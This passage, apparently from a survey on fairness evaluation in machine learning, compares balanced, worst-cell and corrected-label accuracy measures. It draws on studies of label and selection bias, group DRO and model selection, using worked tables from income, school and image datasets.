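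*Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) reported unfavourable results on test data that was apparently unbalanced, although Li and colleagues also cite it as an example of favourable results on balanced tests. Its published rates imply that about 13% of the women and 30% of the men in its Adult test data were high earners, close to the original mix. Without examples, GPT-3.5 recognised 84% of high-earning men but only 36% of high-earning women, a gap of 48 points, compared with 12 for a small neural network. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) also seems to have used an unbalanced test, since it describes using half of Adult for evaluation and doesn't mention balancing.

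The description fits Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, much better. They introduced FCG and the three mixes of examples and tested them on 512 records, which they balanced by group and label without explaining why. They reported that examples of women made GPT-3.5 fairer and more accurate on Adult, and that FCG improved it further.

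The published results are enough to calculate the true and false positive rates for each sex, and from those to estimate the results for the original mix. The calculation below assumes that the rates within each cell stay the same. Both sets of examples contain only women, half of them high earners. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy, balanced test | Accuracy, original mix | Demographic parity gap, balanced test | Demographic parity gap, original mix | Equal opportunity gap, either mix |
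|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 82% | 22.3 | 24 | 32.0 |
| Women, one random selection | 74.8% | 78% | 14.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Women, selected by FCG | 77.9% | 72% | 6.6 | 20 | 2.3 |

FCG raises the share of high earners the model correctly identifies from 45% to 87%, but it also raises the share of low earners mislabelled as high earners from 8% to 31%. These changes improve accuracy when half the people are high earners but reduce it on the original mix, where only a quarter are, so the accuracy ranking reverses. On that mix, FCG would be less accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which scores 76%. Most of the improvement in demographic parity would also disappear.

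The improvement in equal opportunity would remain. Without examples, GPT-3.5 recognised 61% of high-earning men and 29% of high-earning women. With FCG, it recognised 88% of the men and 86% of the women. Each rate is based on 128 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. A random test set of the same size would have included only about 19 high-earning women.

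## School records: test sets with corrected labels

In the cases so far, researchers scored classifiers against the labels in the data. Balancing changes how much each example counts but doesn't correct wrong labels. If the labels come from a biased person, a model can still score higher on a balanced test set by copying that person's mistakes.

Suppose 200 girls and 200 boys take a course, and half of each group deserve to pass. Their teacher grades the girls correctly but fails 40 of the 100 deserving boys, the ones who often go out in the evening. One model reproduces the teacher's decisions exactly. Another correctly predicts whether each student deserves to pass. Each table entry gives the result for the copying model, then for the correct one, with gaps in percentage points.

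| Test set | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap (maximum) | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels, as collected | 100%, 90% | 0, 29 | 20, 0 |
| Teacher's labels, four equal cells | 100%, 93% | 0, 29 | 0, 14 |
| Correct labels | 90%, 100% | 40, 0 | 20, 0 |

By the teacher's labels, the correct model is both less accurate and unfair, because it passes 40 of the 140 boys the teacher failed. Balancing raises its accuracy by only three points and hides the one warning sign, the copying model's demographic parity gap of 20 points. To make the cells equal, the evaluator gives more weight to the boys the teacher passed and less to those the teacher failed, as if the teacher had been right about all of them.

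### The fair world framework

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023), in *How to be fair?*, describe this situation with two distributions. P is the distribution of people and labels in a fair world, which nobody can observe. Some process distorts P into P_D, which supplies both the training and the test data. In this framework, a good model is one that would be accurate in the fair world.

Label bias keeps the same people in the data but flips some of their labels. If the chance of a flip depends only on the true label and the group, then for people with features *x* in group *a*,

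P_D(Y = 1 | *x*, *a*) = (1 − *f*) P(Y = 1 | *x*, *a*) + *g* P(Y = 0 | *x*, *a*)

where *f* is the chance that a true positive in the group gets a negative label, and *g* the chance that a true negative gets a positive one. As an example, Favier and colleagues cite a US health care algorithm that used medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, although less money had gone to Black patients with the same needs.

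Selection bias leaves the labels right but removes some people. If the chance of entering the data depends only on label and group, it multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant for each group:

odds in the data = odds in the fair world × (chance that a positive enters / chance that a negative enters)

Balancing can help here. Suppose the teacher grades everyone correctly, but half of the deserving boys and half of the undeserving girls are missing from the data. That leaves 50 passing and 100 failing boys, and 100 passing and 50 failing girls. A perfect model passes a third of the boys and two-thirds of the girls, a demographic parity gap of 33 points. Weighting the four combinations of gender and grade equally returns the gap to zero, its value in the fair world.

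Favier and colleagues prove more generally that if selection works against one group's positives but not the other's, and the features carry some information about the label, even the fair distribution has a demographic parity gap on the selected data. Forcing that gap to zero moves the model away from the fair world. Favier and colleagues also show that Kamiran and Calders' weights reverse this kind of selection when positives are equally common in both groups in the fair world and the data have the right overall share of positives.

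### Simulated bias

Testing these ideas requires data with both true and distorted labels. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated such data. They objected that researchers accept that labels are biased when designing a fair method, then ignore the bias when testing it. In their simulation, the true label was independent of the protected attribute, but errors in the recorded label depended on it.

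The researchers trained classifiers on the recorded labels and measured accuracy by F1. The fairer classifiers sometimes scored lower than the ordinary one when tested against the recorded labels, the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But they scored higher when tested against the true labels, and their lead grew as the researchers added more label bias.

In another experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% and also made positives from the protected group rarer in the training data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to that group. Two methods that equalised the groups using the training data, including Kamiran and Calders' weights, over-corrected and became unfair to the other group. Both kinds of unfairness reduced accuracy. A method that enforced equal positive rates on a separate, undistorted, unlabelled sample avoided both.

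They also added label bias to the COMPAS court records, treating the original reoffending labels as true. When they subsampled the data beforehand so that reoffending was equally common in both groups, fairness improved accuracy against the original labels. Without subsampling, fairness reduced accuracy when label bias was small and improved it only once the bias was large enough.

Simple arithmetic can produce this crossover. Suppose 50% of one group and 40% of another deserve a positive label, and a biased grader wrongly rejects deserving people who make up a share *b* of the second group. A model that copies the grader mislabels that same share. A model that accepts 50% of both groups must mislabel at least 10% of the second group. The equal-rate model can therefore be more accurate only if *b* exceeds 10% and the model accepts mostly the right people.

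One reviewer for the NeurIPS conference suspected that the paper was attacking a straw man, because in the reviewer's experience researchers with biased labels usually know that their accuracy scores measure agreement with those labels. Another reviewer objected that the paper's own method assumes a fair unlabelled sample, which is hard to find. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers remained dissatisfied with the experiments.

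### Exam results and strangers' guesses

Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, collected biased labels from people because simulated bias may be simpler than real prejudice. They used records of secondary school students and treated passing or failing the exam as the fair label. For the biased label, they asked participants to predict each student's grade from a short profile.

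*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes the procedure. Each profile gave eight of the more than 30 recorded attributes, with a common male or female first name to convey the student's sex. In a pilot study, some participants saw the same profiles with the sexes swapped. Participants predicted lower grades for some profiles when the student was presented as a boy. Reading that boys do worse at school sometimes strengthened this effect, so the main study also showed such information to some participants.

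Lenders gives three reasons for treating the exam results as fair. Every student sat the exam, whereas a rejected loan applicant never gets the chance to repay. Teachers usually grade with set criteria. The pass rate for girls was 84.3%, only 3.5 percentage points higher than for boys. She adds that students may still have had unequal opportunities to prepare, for example because only some families can afford tutors.

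Even an unprejudiced participant would often guess a student's exam result wrong, because eight attributes give only limited information about exam performance. The difference between the participants' labels and the exam labels therefore includes both bias against boys and ordinary error about all students.

*ABCFair* used 856 of these student records to compare ten fairness methods. It trained every method on the guesses, then scored it against both the guesses and the exam results. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the exam results. For demographic parity, such a reversal can only come from the accuracy scores, because the fairness gap depends on the predictions and not on the labels.

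The ranking comes from one small dataset and five random splits, so the order of similar methods may be partly due to chance. *ABCFair* also expects some bias to remain in the exam results, though it describes them as less biased than the guesses.

### Adding known bias to student data

Nobody controls the amount or type of bias in human guesses. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) took real student records with small differences between the sexes, assumed that the records represented a fair world, and distorted them in known ways. They treated men or boys as the disadvantaged group in each dataset because these students passed slightly less often or made up half of a balanced set.

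| Dataset | Students | Men or boys | Pass rate | Women's lead in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student (Portuguese course) | 649 | 40.9% | 84.6% | 5.7 points |
| StudentBalanced | 532 | 50% | 81.2% | 0 |
| OULADstem (online science or technology course) | 7,040 | 81.7% | 48.2% | 2.5 points |
| OULADsocial (online social science course) | 7,632 | 11.6% | 48.7% | 2.6 points |

They added one type of bias at a time, at ten strengths:

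- **Label bias** lowers every disadvantaged student's score, adds some random noise to all scores, and then applies the original pass mark. On a 20-point scale, a strength of 0.3 takes about three points off a boy's grade.
- **Random selection** removes disadvantaged students at random.
- **Self-selection** also removes only disadvantaged students, but mostly those with low scores, as when weaker candidates from one group are less likely to apply.
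- **Malicious selection** removes disadvantaged students who passed and privileged students who failed.

The researchers trained models on the distorted data, with or without a fairness method, and scored each model on both the distorted and the original data for the same test students. They tried three learning algorithms but mainly report results for random forests, which combine many decision trees and were the most accurate and stable.

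### Which measures go wrong

Legast and colleagues compared five measures: accuracy, the demographic parity gap, the equalized odds gap (maximum), consistency and the generalized entropy index. The last two compare individuals. Consistency measures how closely each person's prediction agrees with those for the five most similar people, counting only people whose prediction matches at least four of the five. The generalized entropy index measures how unevenly a model distributes undeserved passes and failures.

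| Measure | Label bias in the test set | Selection bias in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Distorted | Distorted |
| Equalized odds gap | Distorted | Distorted, but less than most |
| Generalized entropy index | Distorted, always understates unfairness | Distorted |
| Demographic parity gap | Unaffected | Distorted most |
| Consistency | Unaffected | Distorted, but less than most |

The first column follows from the definitions. Label bias does not change the people or the predictions, so it can only affect measures that use labels. Selection bias changes who is in the test set, so it can affect all five measures, although its distortions were generally smaller than those from label bias.

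Some of the distortion in equalized odds is probably noise. Random and malicious selection remove people at random within each cell, so they leave the expected true and false positive rates unchanged, just as balancing does, but those rates are then calculated from fewer people. Self-selection can change the expected rates because it removes the weakest students within a cell, and those who remain may be easier or harder to classify. Equal cell weights would undo the effect of malicious selection on the demographic parity gap, but could not replace the weak students removed by self-selection.

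If malicious selection removed from OULADstem half of the men who passed and half of the women who failed, a model that predicted every remaining result correctly would have a demographic parity gap of about 35 points, up from 2.5. Legast and colleagues found the same pattern among their trained models under malicious selection and self-selection. The models that did best on the fair test set had about the same accuracy and demographic parity gap on the distorted test set as the model with no fairness method, so a gap near zero on the distorted set was a sign of an unfair model.

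### Biased training data did less harm than biased test data

Selection bias affected the models much less than it affected their scores. Random selection made almost no difference on the large OULAD datasets, even when the researchers kept only nine of the 17 features. With all 17 features, self-selection also did little harm there, and malicious selection did much harm only at extreme strengths. With nine features, the forests relied more on sex and became less fair.

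In some of these cases, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training was better than including a distorted sample of it. Under self-selection, models trained on the reduced OULAD features without men were overall at least as good as models trained on the original data. This approach worked on OULAD because the relation between features and results was similar for both sexes, but it failed on the small Student datasets. Legast and colleagues cite other researchers who suggest saving scarce high-quality data on a disadvantaged group for testing instead of training, and the OULAD result supports this suggestion.

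Label bias was much more damaging, reducing accuracy and fairness on most datasets because the models learned the wrong relation between features and results. On OULADsocial, overall accuracy hardly fell because the bias affected only the 12% of students who were men, but the harm still showed in the measures that compare groups.

### Which fairness methods worked

Legast and colleagues tested eight methods on StudentBalanced and the two OULAD datasets. The table gives their overall verdicts on the methods, based on results on the fair test set and excluding the most extreme levels of bias. "Restores" means that results came close to those of a model trained on the original data, and "harms" means that the method introduced significant unfairness.

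| Method | How it works | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Applies Kamiran and Calders' weights in training | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Massaging | Changes borderline training labels until both groups pass equally often | Helps | Harms | Harms |
| Unawareness | Deletes the protected attribute | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Equalized odds post-processing | Changes some predictions at random to equalise error rates | No help | No help | No help |
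| Calibrated equalized odds | Gives some people their group's average score | No help | Harms | Harms |
| Reject option, demographic parity | Changes uncertain predictions in the disadvantaged group's favour | Restores | Harms | Harms |
| Reject option, equal opportunity | Same, with a different target | Mixed | Mixed | Harms |
| Reject option, average odds | Same, with a different target | Mixed | Mixed | No help |

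Four of the eight methods helped against label bias, but only two helped against either kind of selection bias. For example, the reject option aimed at demographic parity has the right target under label bias, which leaves the demographic parity gap unchanged. Selection bias distorts the gap, so the method adjusts for a difference that would not exist in the fair world.

Massaging has the same problem, and it also replaces correct labels with wrong ones. Self-selection makes this worse because the disadvantaged students who remain are stronger than average, yet massaging and the reject option can only change results further in their favour.

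On OULADstem with label bias, switching from biased to fair test labels reversed the conclusion, much as in *ABCFair*. The reject option methods aimed at demographic parity and equal opportunity were the two best on the fair labels but looked poor on the biased ones. Massaging, unawareness and equalized odds post-processing looked good on the biased labels but lost much accuracy on the fair ones. Unawareness did so because the researchers had lowered the men's scores, and men are 82% of the students. Most training labels were therefore biased downward, and a model that cannot see sex learns to judge the women too harshly as well.

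It is less certain that reweighing works against selection bias than the table suggests. Selection bias had little effect on results for the OULAD datasets with all 17 features, so a method could come close to the original results without correcting much. In Wick and colleagues' simulation, which also included label bias, the same weights over-corrected. In Favier and colleagues' simulated data, the weights worked less well against selection bias than the researchers expected, perhaps because random forests respond weakly to weights. Legast and colleagues also used random forests, so that explanation doesn't account for the difference between the two studies.

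StudentBalanced adds little evidence about error rates. For label bias, the researchers split its 532 students into ten parts and tested on one part at a time. Each part has about 53 students. About ten of them failed, roughly five of each sex. A false positive rate based on five people can change only in steps of 20 percentage points, and taking the larger of two absolute differences inflates the equalized odds gap further.

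### What "no trade-off" means

Several methods improved both accuracy and fairness on the fair test set, and Legast and colleagues conclude that the two do not trade off when the test data are unbiased. Demographic parity and equalized odds also improved together, as did measures of group and individual fairness.

Some of this agreement follows from the experiment's design. If both groups deserve to pass equally often, a perfect model satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, so any method that brings predictions close enough to the correct labels will improve all the measures. Dutta and colleagues' ideal distributions remove the trade-off in a similar way.

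This result was not guaranteed for every method, however. Wick and colleagues point out that a model that guesses at random is also fair, so a method can make a model fairer without making it more accurate. Equalized odds post-processing sometimes reduced the gaps on the fair test set, but usually lowered accuracy when it did. The experiments therefore show that a developer can avoid a trade-off between fairness and accuracy when the groups are alike and the method is suitable.

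### Was the original data fair?

All of these conclusions depend on the original student records being fair. Legast and colleagues chose the records mainly because women and men passed at nearly equal rates. Cooper and Abrams say that research on fairness and accuracy assumes, without examining the assumption, that strict mathematical equality can adequately model fairness. Equal pass rates can hide label bias. For example, if 60% of women and 50% of men deserved to pass, and a biased marker failed one in six of the deserving women, both groups would pass at 50%.

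School records can also hide selection bias. Legast and colleagues justify their model of self-selection with research finding that less qualified women are less likely to apply in male-dominated fields. The OULADstem course is itself 82% men. If less qualified women avoided it, its nearly equal pass rates would come from the kind of selection that the experiment is meant to add. The OULAD labels also count withdrawing from a course as failing it, although students may withdraw for reasons unrelated to ability.

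To make StudentBalanced fair, the researchers removed 117 girls who had passed, about a third of all the girls who did, so that the pass rates of girls and boys matched. Removing people by sex and result would normally count as selection bias. They also left the original Student data out of the comparison of methods because its 5.7-point difference violated their assumption of equality. Lenders and Calders treat exam results from the same collection of student records as fair, with a difference of 3.5 points, so the line between a fair dataset and an unfair one is partly a judgement.

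Legast and colleagues acknowledge that real data may contain bias, but argue that their experiments still measure the difference between a given starting point and a known distortion of it. This is enough to show that a distorted test set can misrank methods, but it is weaker support for choosing a method in practice, where several kinds of bias may occur together and the groups may really differ. Legast and colleagues also didn't test methods that build fairness into training, which is how many of the debiased face classifiers work.

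### When nobody has the fair labels

Ordinary datasets have only one set of labels. Legast and colleagues list nine earlier comparisons of fairness methods, two of which had data with both biased and fairer labels. Other options include synthetic data and census records from a less biased period, but Legast and colleagues warn that some of these substitutes are likely to have their own biases.

Even without fair labels, the data can rule out some explanations. Favier and colleagues give an invented example with 63 men and 37 women, in which 45 men and 10 women have positive labels. Could label bias alone have produced this difference if both sexes deserved positive labels equally often?

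All the men with a doctorate have positive labels, and all the men with only a bachelor's degree have negative ones. If flips depended only on sex and true label, some labels in these two groups should be wrong in each direction. None appear to be, so unless every label is reversed, the men's labels must be correct and their true share of positives is 45/63, or 71%. Among the women, two-thirds of those with a doctorate have positive labels, so the bias can have removed at most a third of the women's true positives. Their true share of positives is therefore at most (10/37)/(2/3), or 41%. The two shares can't be equal, so this kind of label bias cannot be the whole explanation.

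The test needs accurate probabilities for every combination of features and group, which real datasets rarely provide. It also assumes that bias depends only on group and true label, but the teacher in the opening example failed only those boys who deserved to pass and went out often. Even when the data pass the test, many different fair worlds could have produced them, and Favier and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell which one did without further information or assumptions.

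## Which accuracy measure should support a fairness claim

Four measures of accuracy have serious supporters in fairness evaluation, and the six cases show that they can rank different classifiers highest. Standard, cell-balanced and worst-cell accuracy weight the cells differently. Accuracy against corrected labels changes which answers count as right.

### The case for each measure

Supporters of standard accuracy want to estimate the errors that real people will face. The scores do this if the test data match the hospital, court or lender that will use the classifier, and the evaluator reports results by group. Any other weighting describes a population the classifier will not serve. *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling* (Shen and Zhao, 2025) makes a similar point about choosing between models, which is that the best validation score is a sound guide only if the validation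 data have the same distribution as the test data. The drawback of standard accuracy is that a classifier can raise its score by relying on group membership.

Supporters of balanced test sets, such as Orgad and Belinkov, reply that a test for bias should not score a classifier higher for being biased. Cell-balanced accuracy measures how well the classifier does when group and label are unrelated, which can be misleading if taken for accuracy in use. On the census records, for example, the prompt with the highest accuracy on a balanced test did worse on the original mix than predicting a low income for everyone. Because cell-balanced accuracy is an average, it can also be fairly high when the classifier does well in three cells and very badly in the fourth.

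A classifier's success with other people doesn't help those in the cell where it fails, and no one can be sure what mix of people it will serve in future. Worst-cell accuracy addresses both concerns. It measures how well the classifier does in its worst cell, and overall accuracy can't fall below it for any mix of people, as long as accuracy within each cell stays the same. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, calls it the most common measure of robustness to them. But it is noisy, and the lowest score may come from a cell that is simply hard to classify.

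Supporters of corrected labels, such as Wick and colleagues, object that all three measures reward a classifier for copying a biased teacher's labels. Using fairer labels reversed some rankings of methods on the school records, but such labels are rare and may have their own biases.

### Three classifiers, four rankings

In the thousand cases from the first section, group 1 has 450 positives and 50 negatives, and group 2 has 50 positives and 450 negatives. Suppose reviewers later find that 80 of the recorded negatives in group 2 should have been positive. Each of the three classifiers below has the same accuracy on both majority pairings.

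| Classifier | Right among 900 majority pairings | Right among 50 negatives in group 1 | Right among 50 positives in group 2 | Standard | Cell-balanced | Worst-cell | Against corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 864 | 30 | 30 | 92.4% | 78% | 60% | 86.4% |
| Intermediate | 810 | 44 | 36 | 89.0% | 85% | 72% | 85.0% |
| Even | 738 | 40 | 40 | 81.8% | 81% | 80% | 87.8% |

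The classifiers rank in a different order on each measure. The even classifier does best on the corrected labels because it called 70 of the 80 mislabelled people positive, and those predictions were correct even though the original labels counted them as mistakes. The intermediate classifier called 20 of the 80 positive, and the shortcut classifier called 10.

The shortcut would not show up in accuracy by group, which is 92.4% for both groups, but it does show up in the true positive rates, which are 96% and 60%. A fairness claim based on standard accuracy therefore also needs the false positive and false negative rates for each group.

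### Will the association last, and may the classifier use it?

The shortcut classifier has the highest standard accuracy when the share of majority pairings is 90%, but the intermediate classifier overtakes it if that share falls below about 77%. Two developers who agree about fairness can therefore prefer different classifiers because they expect different shares in the future. Shen and Zhao include such a forecast by weighting the validation data to match the target population, which is hard to estimate.

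Even when an association makes forecasts reliable, whether the classifier should use it is a separate question. Pfohl and colleagues restrict their analysis to settings where accurate prediction for every group serves the fairness goal. They consider this justified when people at higher risk benefit more from the intervention and there is no limit on how many people can receive it. A clinic with ten places doesn't meet the second condition. An employer who refuses to use pregnancy to predict absence has a goal other than accurate prediction.

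### Equal weights: a population or a probe?

Few real populations have equal numbers of people in every combination of group and label. Shen and Zhao make the weaker assumption that the groups are the same size within each label in the test data, but even this is more typical of benchmarks than of places where people use classifiers.

Equal weights are easier to defend when the goal is to test the model. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) subtracts accuracy on a balanced test set from accuracy on the official one, and treats a small difference as a sign that the classifier serves all groups equally well. In the table, the difference is 14.4 points for the shortcut classifier, 4 for the intermediate one and 0.8 for the even one. But the difference would be zero for a classifier that was right on 80% of majority pairings, 100% of one minority pairing and 60% of the other, so evaluations need to report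 the cell accuracies as well.

### Where worst-cell accuracy comes from

Worst-cell accuracy grew out of distributionally robust optimization, a way of training a model for the worst of many possible test distributions. Sagawa and colleagues argue that allowing every distribution close to the training data makes models guard against implausible cases. They allow only new mixes of known cells, which simplifies the problem:

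worst-case error = maximum over all mixes of Σ (cell's share × error in the cell) = highest error in any cell

Overall error is a weighted average of the error rates in each cell, so it can't exceed the worst cell's error rate. It equals that rate when the whole population belongs to the worst cell. Group DRO minimises this worst-cell error in training.

The guarantee is conservative. In the table, the even classifier beats the intermediate one on worst-cell accuracy, but it would make fewer errors overall only if positives from group 2 were more than half the population. The guarantee fails if the people within a cell change. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* altered the makeup of CelebA's minority cell, the accuracy of PDE, a leading method, fell there by about 34.7%.

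Recent methods have raised worst-cell accuracy far above that of ordinary training. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces POTER, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble a reference set of mostly minority pairings. The paper compares POTER with other methods, including LEIA, also from 2026. The table gives worst-cell accuracy, then average accuracy. CivilComments is a collection of online comments, some of them toxic, that mention groups such as women or Muslims.

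| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6%, 97.3% | 47.7%, 94.9% | 58.6%, 92.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6%, 92.7% | 89.3%, 92.6% | 69.0%, 89.9% |
| LEIA | 90.7%, 93.3% | 85.0%, 95.2% | 72.9%, 90.9% |
| POTER | 90.9%, 92.7% | 90.4%, 91.2% | 71.0%, 89.9% |

Group DRO needs group labels for all the training data, while LEIA and POTER need them only for validation data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, needing fewer labels is a bigger advance than the small gains in accuracy. The CelebA test split has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 90% on that group has a standard error of 2.2 points, twice POTER's lead over Group DRO.

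Wrong training labels can undo much of the progress in worst-cell accuracy. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels at random, Group DRO's worst-cell accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, and POTER's from 90.9% to 85.3%. Mislabelled examples produce large errors, so a method that concentrates on large errors learns from the wrong labels.

Evaluators also use the measure for models that were never trained on the task. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) applies it to vision-language models on CelebA and UrbanCars, and also reports their accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition.

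### How noise distorts the lowest score

Lum and colleagues showed that noise inflates gaps between groups. It also lowers measured worst-cell accuracy. If a classifier is right 80% of the time in every cell and each cell has 50 test examples, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74% with four cells and 70% with 16. In the table of three classifiers, the even classifier's eight-point lead over the intermediate one in worst-cell accuracy is a difference of four correctly classified people.

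*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) describes the same fall when the number of groups increases, and proposes averaging accuracy over the few lowest-scoring groups instead. In its most varied setting, choosing models by the average of the three lowest-scoring groups almost always gave fairer results.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how often an apparent improvement in the worst group is real. They compared prompts for a language model that flags toxic comments. For each identity mentioned in the comments, they averaged the model's accuracy on toxic comments with its accuracy on non-toxic comments, then took the lowest of these averages. The best of 36 prompts improved this figure by 1.9 points. If no prompt had been better than the original, the best of 36 would still have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average. The identity with the lowest score stayed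 the same in fewer than half of the bootstrap resamples.

The number of groups also affected the results. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, 17 of 22 prompts significantly improved accuracy over the whole test set. When Marchenko and Somov divided the same examples at random into ten groups, none of the prompts significantly improved the lowest group accuracy.

The lowest score can also understate progress. In a test on comments in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the weakest language, by 6.1 points. The lowest score rose by only 2.4 points because accuracy on German fell slightly and became the new minimum.

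### Does ignoring the attribute cost anything?

A classifier that ignores the protected attribute can lose accuracy even when the data are balanced. The first section gave one case, in which the same label goes with different features in different groups. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that removing the attribute can reduce accuracy even when it adds no information to the other features.

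The setting is linear regression without noise, where the target and the spurious feature are both exact weighted sums of the other features. Because there are fewer training examples than features, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

In their simplest example, the target is 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ and the spurious feature *s* is *z*₁ + α*z*₂. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* is 1 and the target is 2.

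- **Without *s*,** the model learns 2*z*₁ and gives *z*₂ no weight.
- **With *s*,** it learns *z*₁ + *s*, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 2. Substituting for *s* gives 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂.

The correct weight on *z*₂ is 2. Keeping *s* therefore reduces the error if α is between 0 and 4 and increases it if α is outside that range. The training data contain no information about *z*₂, and *s* supplies a guess that may be good or bad.

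Balancing the data does not determine whether removing *s* helps or hurts accuracy. Khani and Liang prove that, with at least four features besides *s*, either outcome is possible for the same values of the target and *s* in training and testing, even if the target and *s* are unrelated. The exception is a target that is an exact multiple of *s*, for which removal never helps. The theorem shows that removal can reduce accuracy on balanced data, but it does not establish how often this happens.

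Their experiment on CelebA does not show such a loss. They trained small networks on 1,000 labelled pictures to detect lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. The last row is calculated from the four cells.

| Pictures | Share | Earrings feature kept | Removed | Removed, with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
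| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Standard accuracy | | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Cell-balanced accuracy | | 73.3% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Removing the feature lowered standard accuracy by one point but raised cell-balanced accuracy by over four, so the loss came from the skew. In self-training, the model with the feature assigns labels to 50,000 unlabelled pictures, and a model without the feature learns from those labels and the original 1,000. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. In a separate experiment on digits, the difference between keeping and removing the feature shrank as the training set grew. The loss that Khani and Liang identify is therefore mainly a concern when labelled data are scarce.

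Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. When hair colour was removed from a model that used both hair colour and earrings, its accuracy on people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

### Do benchmark skews resemble real ones?

Researchers often build benchmarks in which more than 95% of examples are majority pairings. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that real associations are usually weaker and affect fewer examples. For each value *a* of the bias attribute, they measure how much knowing it changes the distribution of labels:

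magnitude = Σ over labels *y* of P(*y*) × log [P(*y*) / P(*y* | *a*)]

Prevalence is the share of examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, prevalence is 100% in the standard benchmarks, 15% for race and risk level in COMPAS, and 8% for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs. On the same scale, the magnitude is 0.51 for both groups in the thousand-case example, but about 0.07 for women and 0.01 for men in the Adult income data.

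Kuang and colleagues then tested four debiasing methods that work without group labels. On heavily skewed coloured digits, ordinary training scored 53.4% on a balanced test set, and the four methods scored 64.6% to 68.5%. With a mild skew, ordinary training scored 91.7% and the methods scored 69.7% to 83.5%. These methods train a second model and give more weight to the examples it gets wrong, which are meant to be the ones that lack the usual association. When most examples have no strong association, the second model learns the real task from them, so the debiased model gives them little weight.

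The results don't cover methods that use group labels, and real skews can be large, as in the biography data, where women are 91% of the nurses. Still, the results show that a high score on a heavily skewed benchmark may not carry over to other data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, and they advise developers to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

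### How model selection brings the reward for bias back

A balanced final test does not help much if the developer chose the model on skewed data. A developer who chose among the three classifiers in the table by their score on a skewed validation set would pick the shortcut classifier. That classifier would score 78% on the balanced test, while one of the rejected classifiers would have scored 85%.

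*Just Train Twice* (2021) shows how large this effect can be. Its method, JTT, trains a model briefly, then trains a second model on data that repeats the examples the first one misclassified. On CelebA, the final model's worst-cell accuracy was 81.1% when the researchers tuned it for worst-cell accuracy on validation data, but 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy. On Waterbirds, the figures were 86.7% and 62.5%. Two other methods that don't use group labels in training showed the same pattern.

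Early stopping can cause the same problem. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) followed a network during training on Waterbirds. As the network unlearned the shortcut, its accuracy on majority pairings fell, which could temporarily lower its average accuracy. A developer who stops training when average validation accuracy drops may stop just as the network is improving.

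The remedy is to weight the validation cells the same way as the final test, which requires group labels for the validation data. This is unreliable when the cells are small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) had two validation examples in each minority group, so measured accuracy in each of those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The study attributes some of its erratic results to this.

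*ShakyPrepend* (2026) recommends tuning for the measure that matters in use when validation data are plentiful, and for overall error when they are scarce. On skewed data, however, tuning for overall error again rewards using the shortcut. Cell-balanced accuracy is a reasonable compromise because it removes that reward and is less noisy than a minimum.

### Published subsamples

An organisation may publish only part of its data as evidence that its decisions are fair. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows that a dishonest organisation could choose a subsample that makes an unfair system look fair. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect, even with independent data from the same population.

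Honest balancing also changes some results, such as by reducing the demographic parity gap, so a reader can't judge a subsample by its score alone. The evaluator should fix the sampling rule before seeing the system's decisions and disclose it along with the cell counts before and after sampling. Having an independent auditor draw the sample from the full records offers stronger protection, because a disclosed rule is only useful if someone can check that the organisation followed it.

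### When to expect unequal performance, and what to report

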